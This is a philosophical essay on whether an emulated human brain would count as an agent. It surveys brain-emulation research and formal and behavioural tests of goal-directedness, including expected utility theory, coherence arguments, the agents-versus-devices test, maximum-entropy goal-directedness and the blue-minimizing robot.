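# Would an emulated human mind be an agent? Agency and the architecture of minds

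## The question and what a brain emulation would copy

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind on a computer. Engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it thinks and acts much as that person did. Nobody has done this for a human, and attempts on worms and flies remain crude. Neuroscientists discuss emulation as a research tool, while philosophers and futurists discuss it as a route to machine intelligence or a kind of survival after death.

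An emulated person would presumably have wants and make plans. Whether it would be an agent is less obvious. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives the word a demanding sense, and people may not meet it. What a person chooses shifts with mood, company and the wording of the options, and some writers conclude that no single goal lies behind the choices. The blogger Scott Alexander's imaginary robot, which fires a laser at anything blue without any aim of ridding the world of blue, is a popular illustration of how behaviour can resemble goal pursuit. If people are like that, their copies should be too. The argument has four premises:

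1. An agent, in the strict sense, is a system whose choices maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function in every context.
2. Human beings do not choose in this way.
3. A faithful emulation of a person keeps that person's dispositions.
4. Nothing in the emulation's later life, including any editing or copying of the software, changes this.

It follows that an emulation of a human being is a non-agent in the strict sense, and remains one.

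That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because "agent" can also mean, more broadly, a system that represents outcomes and selects actions for their expected effects, to some degree and in some contexts. Anyone who books a dentist's appointment is an agent in this sense. The third premise, which I will call the copying premise, implies that an emulation would have this ordinary purposefulness as well as the inconsistency, so a faithful copy of someone who schemes would also scheme.

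### Utility, expected utility and policy

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, to represent how strongly the chooser prefers it. Suppose a woman has a job interview. Arriving on time has a utility of 10 for her and arriving late a utility of 2. A taxi gets her there on time with probability 0.9 and a bus with probability 0.6, and she doesn't care about the fare. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

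- Taxi: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2
- Bus: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

An agent in the strict sense takes the taxi, and takes it again next week at the same odds and stakes, whether it is cheerful or tired. If the woman takes the taxi when cheerful and the bus when tired, no utilities for being late and being on time make both choices best unless the two are equal. The definition requires a fixed utility function because a theorist who could give her a new one for every mood could fit almost anything she does.

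A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. Every person has a policy, and so does Alexander's robot. Strict agency, as the first premise defines it, depends only on the policy, so a copy with the same policy as its original is a strict agent if and only if the original is.

### From a brain to a running model

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set the terms of the subject in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which they wrote in 2008 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In their usage a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. They also give a strict version. Let a brain have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I and produces outputs O through a map g:

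x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X, rule F and output map G simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs when started from a nearly matching state. It emulates the brain if it does this and F is the same as the brain's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Brains probably fail this strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system drifts away from any copy that starts in a slightly different state. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of the woman with the interview would then make choices she might have made, about as often as she would have made them, even if some individual choices differed. That is enough for a claim about dispositions.

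*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between a simulation and an emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the language model will probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would retrieve the real one or report that it has none. A simulation that matches a person's everyday choices through a different mechanism is not guaranteed to match them in situations the person never wrote about.

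To build an emulation, researchers would first record as much activity in the living brain as they can. They would then preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To turn the map into a simulation, modellers give each neuron an equation for its response to input and each connection a strength. A computer then updates the network in small time steps. The model also needs a body and surroundings, physical or virtual, so that light and sound reach its sensory neurons and its motor neurons move something.

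The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail that the model might need to keep. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds detail to the one before.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as modules, and the links between them |
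| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages and modulation states |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
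| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, the experts favored levels 4 to 6. Two of them thought a coarser model might do, and two suspected that early emulations would need elements of levels 8 and 9. All of these answers assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level the fine detail stops affecting what happens above it. Physicists can predict the light of a laser without following each atom, but they cannot predict a turbulent fluid this way. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if brains are like the fluid at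 every level.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, made a different complaint in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said the white paper behind the roadmap dealt almost exclusively with acquiring structural data. It did not explain how to work out what an unknown component does, and without that nobody can say which details to keep.

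The roadmap also distinguishes grades of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning but does not reproduce any particular person. An "individual" emulation resembles the activity of the original brain more than that of any other, and retains most of the person's memories and skills. The copying premise requires at least the individual grade, and perhaps a little more, since a copy could meet that grade and still have a noticeably worse temper than the original. The premise does not require the emulation to be conscious or to count as the same person, which the roadmap lists as separate achievements.

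### Wiring diagrams and models that behave

A connectome does nothing by itself, and news of progress often blurs the line between having the map and having a model that behaves.

The maps have improved a great deal since 1986, when researchers traced the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete worm connectomes since then. Researchers later mapped the brain of the adult fruit fly, which has around 140,000 neurons. In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published a map of the male fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons, including those in the nerve cord that serves as its spinal cord. Proofreading that map took 44 person-years, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

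Only small pieces of mouse and human brains have been densely reconstructed. The largest from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the animal's roughly 70 million neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping the rest would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. The largest from a human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

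Working models of brains lag behind maps of their wiring. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known fly model in *Nature* in 2024. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that little went into it besides the wiring. Every neuron had the same threshold, time constant and other settings. The team set the strength of each connection by scaling the connectome's synapse counts by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Even so, activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* credits the model with predicting motor behaviour at 95% accuracy, but the passage it quotes from the paper makes this narrower claim about feeding neurons.

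In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected the model to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claims and its plan to emulate a mouse within two years. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains the mechanism. When the virtual leg touches sugar, software activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a small, hand-picked set of the neurons that carry signals down from the brain, and uses them to direct a body model that other researchers had already built. Eon Systems' *Embodied brain emulation* (2026) calls the fly a work in progress. Shiu also co-authored the 2025 survey of the field, and its web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, discloses his equity in Eon.

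Within days of the *Cell* paper, hobbyists had produced demonstrations of the male fly's connectome playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find, and most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays a rhythm game had overlearned one track and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, so the skill may come from the controller. Inferring agency from such behaviour requires first checking that the copied wiring produces it.

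Some newer projects called "digital twins" appear to be simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, since a model can predict a brain's responses without copying their causes. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* reports that a San Francisco company, Exin, had an AI system fit a model to the brain signals and movements of one live mouse over three nights. That work has not passed peer review.

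The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers almost never have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. This smaller gap matters more for the copying premise. Without both, researchers can hardly check whether a model behaves like that animal or only like its species, so for now the premise has to rest on argument.

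### Why a good enough copy should keep a person's dispositions

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines replacing a brain one neuron at a time. A tiny device learns how a neuron responds to its inputs and then takes its place. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the whole brain works as it would have, and the person's behaviour doesn't change at any step. Once every neuron has been replaced, the result is a functional isomorph, a system with a computational element for every relevant part of the brain and the same pattern of causes and effects between them.

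Chalmers uses the story to argue that the isomorph would be conscious. Biological theorists of consciousness reject that conclusion because they think experience depends on living tissue. They can still accept the earlier step about behaviour, which is the only step the copying premise relies on.

The argument depends on several conditions. Chalmers grants that if a neuron does something no computer can calculate, no software isomorph is possible. Each replacement must also be exact, or inexact by less than the brain's own noise, because small errors across 86 billion neurons may not cancel out. The copy must also include anything else relevant in the brain, including parts that are not neurons and parts smaller than neurons. The argument therefore establishes that a perfect copy keeps the person's policy, which is close to true by definition, but it leaves open whether people could make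 a good enough copy.

### Mandelbaum's objection

In *Everything and More* (2022), Eric Mandelbaum argues that enthusiasts like emulation because they expect it to copy a mind without anyone having to understand it. They assume that recording the wiring will also capture the psychology. But a wiring diagram omits serotonin, dopamine, norepinephrine, histamine and many neuropeptides. These are neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons behave, and they can silence a whole circuit or switch it on. In *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without altering a single connection. If mood and motivation can change while the wiring stays the same, the wiring does not determine them.

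The evidence for this part of the objection is strong, and people in the field largely agree with it. Zanichelli and colleagues say that current models still mostly leave out neuromodulation, and Mineault adds that a connectome lacks even the exact strength of each synapse. But the objection applies more to a wiring diagram than to the roadmap. Level 5 of the roadmap includes modulation states and level 6 includes neurotransmitter concentrations, and both levels fall within the range that the 2007 workshop favoured. Mandelbaum answers that each step down the levels requires more data and pushes emulation further into the future. That may well be right, but it concerns when a faithful emulation could exist and doesn't help answer how one would behave.

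He argues, more radically, that an emulation might have no desires. Wanting something, he suggests, seems to involve feeling a certain way, and an emulation might have no feelings if feelings depend on biology. Without desires, it would not do anything on its own, however intelligent it was. It might not even have beliefs, since on many theories a state is a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action.

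This different argument would lead to a much stronger version of the original conclusion, that the emulation would not be an agent even in the broad sense. But I think the reasoning is hard to defend if the copy reproduces the brain's causes and effects. Mandelbaum assumes for the sake of argument that mental events are physical events. If so, whatever moves a hungry person towards the kitchen is a physical process, and a model that reproduces the effects of that process will send its virtual body to the virtual kitchen, whether or not it feels hungry. Someone might decline to call this "desire", but the behaviour would be the same. The upload could sit and do nothing only if the copy had left out the mechanisms of motivation, which is again a question about the brain's chemistry.

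### Missing hormones, body and learning

To pursue a goal, a person has to represent an outcome, want it, keep the intention and act on it. A copying error that impairs any of these abilities makes the copy less goal-directed than the original. Other errors change what the person wants or believes without impairing these abilities, and they produce a different person who may be just as goal-directed.

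Missing or inaccurate brain chemistry can make an emulation inert or change its character. If the model omits a modulator that a circuit needs to switch on, that circuit stays off, and a copy without working motivational circuits could be as inert as Mandelbaum fears. If the model includes the modulator at the wrong level, the emulation's character is more likely to change. Mandelbaum cites work linking testosterone, cortisol and serotonin to aggression. An emulation with the wrong levels of these might be more aggressive than the original but still able to plan just as carefully.

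It is harder to judge how much of the body an emulation would need to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires only the brain and some parts of the body. Mandelbaum agrees that bodies are no deep obstacle, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely add stand-ins for senses and limbs. Fly research casts some doubt on this. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a map in which sensory neurons mostly influence motor neurons in the same body part. Wilson, one of the scientists it quotes, thinks these local loops, and not the fly's cognitive regions, probably drive most of its actions. A fly emulation that left out everything below the neck would lose much of what makes a fly look purposeful.

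People probably depend less on such loops for the behaviour at issue here. A person paralysed from the neck down still makes plans and asks others to carry them out. An emulation with no body would lose the ability to act on its goals, but builders could restore much of that ability with a text channel or a robot. Losing bodily signals such as hunger, pain and fatigue would also remove some of its goals. I would count that mainly as a change in what the copy wants, unless it lost so many wants that it had little left to act on.

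An emulation has less room for error in how it models learning. A brain stores new memories partly by strengthening and weakening synapses, and many models keep their synapses fixed. An emulation built that way could recall the person's past and might hold a conversation, but it could keep a new intention only while ongoing activity in the network sustained it, so it could hardly follow a plan over weeks. If its synapses changed by slightly wrong rules, the emulation could keep pursuing goals while its habits and tastes drifted away from the original person's.

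Losing a whole region of the brain may be hard to notice. WYSO's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) reports on mice that researchers bred without most of their cerebral cortex. The mice moved well enough that an observer would not have guessed at the loss, but they did poorly on memory tasks. In people, too, damage to the frontal lobes can disrupt planning while leaving other abilities in place. The mice had an advantage that a faulty emulation would lack, because their brains developed around the gap and they found other strategies. If a scan missed part of an adult brain, the rest of the model would still be set up to receive signals from that part.

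None of these faults seems likely to turn a person into an agent in the strict sense. The original argument can therefore hold even if the copying is quite flawed, as long as the errors don't happen to install one fixed utility function, which random damage almost certainly wouldn't do. I would pay most attention to the omission of bodily change, because some human inconsistency comes from changing bodily states, as with the woman who takes the bus when she is tired. An emulation whose hormones and fatigue stayed at one setting would lose that source of inconsistency but would still respond to company and to the wording of a question. It would therefore fall short of the strict definition, though it might do so by less than the person did.

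## Judging agency from behaviour

Nobody can read a utility function off a brain scan, so people who argue about whether humans are agents rely mostly on human behaviour. People who knew an emulation would have to judge it the same way. There are several methods for judging agency from behaviour, and they give conflicting results even for simple machines. Under one of them, the second premise, that humans do not maximise a fixed utility function, is false for a reason that isn't specific to humans.

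### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. She could trace the electrical signals through the machine, which Dennett calls the physical stance. If she knew the program, she could work through its instructions, assuming that every part does its job, which is the design stance. Or she could ask which move would be best for a player with the computer's goals and information, which is the intentional stance. By 1971 the intentional stance was the only practical one during a game, because the best programs had become too complex even for their designers to follow.

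Dennett calls something an intentional system if people can at least sometimes explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Whether the label applies therefore depends on what the observer is trying to do. Someone playing against a computer treats it as a rational player, while a repairman treats it as a set of circuits, and neither is mistaken. Dennett sees no point in asking whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, since the predictions are the same whatever one calls them. People use the same method on animals all the time. Someone who knows nothing about mouse brains still expects a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another to go for the cheese.

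When a prediction fails, observers using this method rarely conclude that the creature is irrational. They suppose that the mouse hadn't noticed the cat, or wasn't hungry. With enough such revisions, they can explain almost anything after the event. Dennett accepts that a few people are so unpredictable that others stop explaining their behaviour by reasons and look for patterns of response, but deciding when to do this is a matter of judgement.

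The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, under which attributing a goal must unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by many different sights and smells, and no single physiological mechanism is likely to cover exactly those cases. Saying that it wants food therefore unites facts that a physiologist would have to treat separately. But one simple mechanism explains every time a thermostat closes its switch, so saying that it wants the room at 65 degrees adds no such unity.

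The woman with the job interview passes both tests. If the taxi didn't turn up, she might ring a friend for a lift or call the office to apologise, and only her wish to get the job connects these actions. A faithful emulation of her would pass too. But passing makes her an agent only in the broad sense, since neither test requires her choices to fit a single utility function.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

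The strict sense comes from work that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did in the 1940s on choices between lotteries. A lottery yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. Write L ≽ M if the chooser likes lottery L at least as much as M, and L ~ M if she is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)N for a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The chooser can always compare them.
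- **Transitivity:** if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity:** if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some probability p, pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. No outcome is so good or so bad that suitable odds could not offset it.
- **Independence:** for any N and any p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Diluting two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

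A chooser's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome x, such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x)

Here L(x) is the probability of x under L. Each sum is a lottery's expected utility, so the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher sum. Only the scale and zero point of u are arbitrary, so au + b represents the same preferences for any a > 0 and any b.

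Continuity explains where the utilities come from. Suppose the woman assigns a utility of 10 to arriving on time and 2 to arriving late, and could also have her interview by phone. If she is indifferent between the phone interview and a gamble with a 0.75 chance of arriving on time and a 0.25 chance of arriving late, the phone interview has a utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. This number summarises her choices and need not match anything she feels or calculates. For ten outcomes, ten utilities capture her preferences between all pairs and all gambles, whereas a list of the pairs alone would have 45 entries.

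Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the probabilities as objective chances, like those of a fair die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, expected utility theorists often use the chooser's own degrees of belief instead. This suits people better, since someone waiting for a bus doesn't know the true chance that it will be late.

A common argument for obeying the axioms, repeated in the blog post *Why you must maximize expected utility*, is that a person who violates one can become a money pump. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. If he starts with A, he will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves him with A again and $3 poorer.

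1. A trader offers him C for A. He prefers C, so he pays 1 and swaps.
2. She offers him B for C. He prefers B, so he pays 1 and swaps.
3. She offers him A for B. He prefers A, so he pays 1 and swaps.

He now has A again and is 3 poorer. Ten cycles cost him 30. No utility function can represent his preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), which is impossible.

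A real person would probably stop after a round or two. Whether such losses would push an emulation towards consistency is a question about the fourth premise. The argument also assumes that the man cares only about what he ends up holding. Katja Grace of AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger. The passenger has paid to leave home and paid again to return, but she doesn't mind, because she wanted the trip.

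### Why every policy maximises something

If people may care about the whole trip and not just where it ends, they may care about any sequence of events, and the theorem rules out no observable behaviour.

Take any policy π, which selects an action π(h) after each history h of observations and actions. Define a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

A policy's total score is the sum of its scores at each step. The highest possible score at each step is 1, and π gets it every time, so over 100 steps π scores 100. A policy that departs from π even once scores at most 99. By this standard π is the best possible policy, and the same construction works for every policy that doesn't involve chance. For policies that do, a utility function that gives everything the same score works, since every policy maximises it.

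In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah uses the construction to show that a system can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in the world. A creature that only twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function scores 1 for each twitch. It can't be exploited by the standard of its own utility function, yet it isn't trying to achieve anything. Shah is answering a popular line of thought about AI, which uses arguments like the money pump to conclude that a sufficiently capable system will maximise expected utility, and infers from this that the system will pursue goals in the world.

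Shah has refuted the inference from coherence to goals, but several related claims survive. A system that cares about outcomes and obeys the axioms must still rank gambles by their expected utility. Engineers may also train machines to bring about particular outcomes, and those machines may well pursue goals because of that training, regardless of the theorem. Shah's construction fits purposeful and pointless policies equally well, so it is no evidence for or against people having goals.

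If utility can attach to anything, the second premise of the argument about emulations is false. The woman who takes the taxi when cheerful and the bus when tired then has an unchanging utility function over histories, which scores 1 for a taxi after a good night's sleep and 1 for a bus after a bad one, so she is an agent in the strict sense. Even the man with circular preferences is one, because an observer can count the A he ends with as a different outcome from the A he started with. The first premise therefore has to limit what counts as an outcome. The natural limit leaves out the chooser's own actions and passing moods, and keeps things like being on time. With this limit, the strict definition has some content, and the woman no longer counts as an agent.

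The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* gives a limit of this kind for a predictable world in which only the final state has value. Suppose a policy steers to X at one moment and to Y at another, although both were reachable each time. Both choices can be optimal only if X and Y have equal value, so the policy cannot be optimal for a preference between them. An observer can still call the policy optimal by assuming that all final states are equally good, but then the policy has no goal.

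*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic and focuses on when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser. It is a bad idea for the twitching creature, because the creature's utility function only restates its list of twitches. Two formal measures make this idea precise in different ways.

### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the matter as a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device explanation directly specifies what the system does after each input. An agent explanation specifies a goal and derives the behaviour from it. An observer who has seen outputs y follow inputs x computes:

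P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is some agent or other, and M_d is its probability if the system is some device. Each is a weighted average over the candidates:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x),  M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x)

Here u ranges over goals, d ranges over devices, and π_u is the policy of an agent that pursues u with occasional errors. The formula assigns "agent" and "device" equal prior probability.

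The weights can favour short descriptions, for example by giving a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If the goal of winning at Go takes 50 bits to state, a mechanical description of the same play takes 1,000 bits, and both fit the moves perfectly, then the agent explanation gets 2^950 times the weight of the mechanical one. This is why Orseau and colleagues think the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, invites the intentional stance even when it only reacts to the board and does not search ahead. The 1-or-0 utility function has no such advantage, because writing it down means writing down the whole policy, which makes it as long as the mechanical description.

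Physics explains a falling stone better than a goal does. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of the stone's path, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. For a thermostat, neither kind of explanation is much better, because its rule and its supposed goal are about equally short.

Orseau and colleagues tried a version of the formula on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four balloons. Their devices reacted only to the cell in front and the last move, while their agents each headed for one of the balloons. The figures below are negative log probabilities, so a lower figure means a better explanation.

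| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changed balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

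The fifth row matters most for human beings. Its agent figure comes from a model that allows a change of goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. An agent model with one permanent goal scored 92.14 on the same path, which is worse than the device figure. So a person who occasionally changes her goal can fail the strict definition and still count as an agent on this test. If she changes it too often, she will no longer count as one, because each change makes the agent explanation less probable.

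The verdict also depends on the observer's choice of candidate explanations and weights, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge. If the weights ignore computing time, a device explanation can include a general program for working out what agents do, so any agent can be described as a device by making the description longer by a fixed amount. If the weights penalise slow devices but ignore the time agents spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by doubling the length penalty on goals, which is reasonable but is also the observer's choice.

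### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a degree instead of choosing between two labels. Their score, MEG, is the improvement in an observer's predictions when she assumes that a system is pursuing a goal, compared with guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

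The sum is over the system's decisions D, and n is the number of options at each. The maximum is over a set of model policies π*, each of which reaches some level of expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible, hence "maximum entropy". The observer assumes only a goal and a level of competence.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it misses it. The model policies choose each direction with a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where a higher β means more reliable pursuit of the goal.

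1. The best-fitting value is β = ln 2. The odds of going the right way are then 2 to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.8.
2. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under this model is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Under random guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score. A system always scores 0 for a goal that its decisions cannot affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure picks up any reliable relation to the goal, including working against it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would fix this.

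When the goal is unknown, they take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions on chosen target variables, such as where the cheese ends up. These targets can exclude the system's own actions, which keeps the measure from being trivial, because every deterministic policy would get the maximum score if the actions were included.

The score still depends heavily on the choice of targets. Suppose the woman is cheerful on 80% of mornings, when she always takes the taxi, and tired on the rest, when she always takes the bus. If punctuality is the only target, the best prediction is a taxi with probability 0.8 every morning, and she scores 0.19, like the mouse. If the targets include her mood, a utility function can favour punctuality on cheerful mornings and lateness on tired ones. It then predicts every choice she makes, and her score rises to 0.69. The observer has to decide before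 calculating the score whether lateness on a tired morning is something anyone could want.

### The blue-minimizing robot

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, by Scott Alexander, describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot rolls forward, sweeps the camera around and computes the average colour of what it sees. If the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires at that part of the scene and moves on. An observer would probably conclude that its purpose is to eliminate blue, and might guess that it kills cancer cells that doctors have stained with blue dye, or fights terrorists who wear blue uniforms. Alexander then adds a side module with human-level intelligence. The module cannot see the program and knows the robot only by its behaviour, so it might well reach the same conclusion.

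If the robot is in a room where a gray projector casts a hologram of a blue object, it ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, with no effect. It does the same on every later visit. To reduce the amount of blue, it would have to destroy the projector. Teaching the module all about holograms doesn't change what the robot does, because the program still makes it find blue and fire.

In the second test, someone fits a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue and blue things look yellow. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and starts shooting yellow things. The intelligent module can see this happening. If it had thought of itself as a crusader against blue, it might be horrified and wonder where its willpower had gone.

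Alexander thinks it is a mistake to credit the robot with a goal at all. One could attribute a more elaborate goal to it, such as minimising whatever its current visual system registers as blue, with an exception for holograms, but he compares this to overfitting a curve. Although the builders may have had a purpose, the robot has only the program they wrote, and Alexander calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer."

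Dennett's intentional stance works well on the robot while it is among ordinary blue objects. It fails in the hologram room, where a rational agent that wanted to eliminate blue would shoot the projector. Ignorance can't explain why the robot doesn't do this once its module understands projectors. The design stance covers all of these cases with one short rule. The robot also fails Bennett's test, because a single mechanism explains every shot.

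The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do little to settle whether the robot is an agent. Nobody can money-pump it, because it doesn't trade. A hologram could drain its battery, but that is a loss only if the robot prefers a full battery, and its behaviour doesn't suggest that it does. The robot trivially maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to following its program, but not one that depends only on how much blue there is in the world.

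"It fires at blue patches" and "it wants less blue" are both short explanations, so the test by Orseau and colleagues may give a near tie when the robot meets only ordinary objects. The robot's response to the hologram breaks the tie. Suppose each explanation allows for a 10% error rate and the robot can shoot either the hologram or the projector. Shooting the hologram has a probability of 0.9 on the device explanation and 0.1 on the agent explanation. If the robot shoots the hologram on three visits in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the device explanation. An observer could restore the tie by proposing that the robot's goal is to hit whatever looks blue to it, but this goal only restates the device rule.

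MEG gives the strangest result, since the same program's score changes with the mix of rooms. Suppose every room contains a blue patch and a gray box, and the robot always shoots the patch. In ordinary rooms the patch is a real blue object. In hologram rooms the box projects the patch, and shooting the box would remove just as much blue. If the goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world, the robot scores 0.69 when all the rooms are ordinary, 0.19 when 80% are, and 0 when half are. If all are hologram rooms, it scores 0.69 again, because it reliably leaves the blue in place. MacDermott and colleagues warn about this kind of sensitivity. Because their score describes behaviour in the situations a system actually meets, two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if they lead to different situations.

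In a comment on Alexander's story, Wei Dai describes a robot that, unlike Alexander's, plans its shots by predicting that they will turn blue cells another colour. The two robots behave identically, so no behavioural test can tell them apart.

### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a system fits the framework researchers used to model it, not a property of the system itself.

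Some of their examples are less damaging than they look. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese has no best strategy, and its wandering looks like any other wandering. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every choice is equally good. MEG is 0 in both cases, provided that the results have equal utility in the model, and that seems right. MacDermott and colleagues present their score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence does not establish a lack of goals.

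Their point about granularity is more serious. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, or whether a tennis player wants to win or to win by a wide margin. Any description of a goal can be given one more condition, and past behaviour often fits both versions. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues supports this. They extended the goal area in a small grid from one square to as many as four. As the goal got easier, success became weaker evidence of pursuing it, and the score for the true goal fell. The score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the best policy went to the nearest squares, just as it would have if those squares were the only goal. An experimenter can rule out some descriptions by moving the cheese or swapping it for cream cheese, but she can't run enough experiments to rule out all but one.

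Agency is even harder to judge when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that each watch the other while deciding where to go. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may just have a poor sense of smell. The standard causal model cannot handle decisions that depend on each other in a loop. Some methods from game theory can, but they can become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This makes it hard to calculate a score for human beings, who spend much of their lives guessing what other people will do, but it does not show that there is no correct score. In chess, too, there is a fact about which moves are best, even though nobody can compute perfect play.

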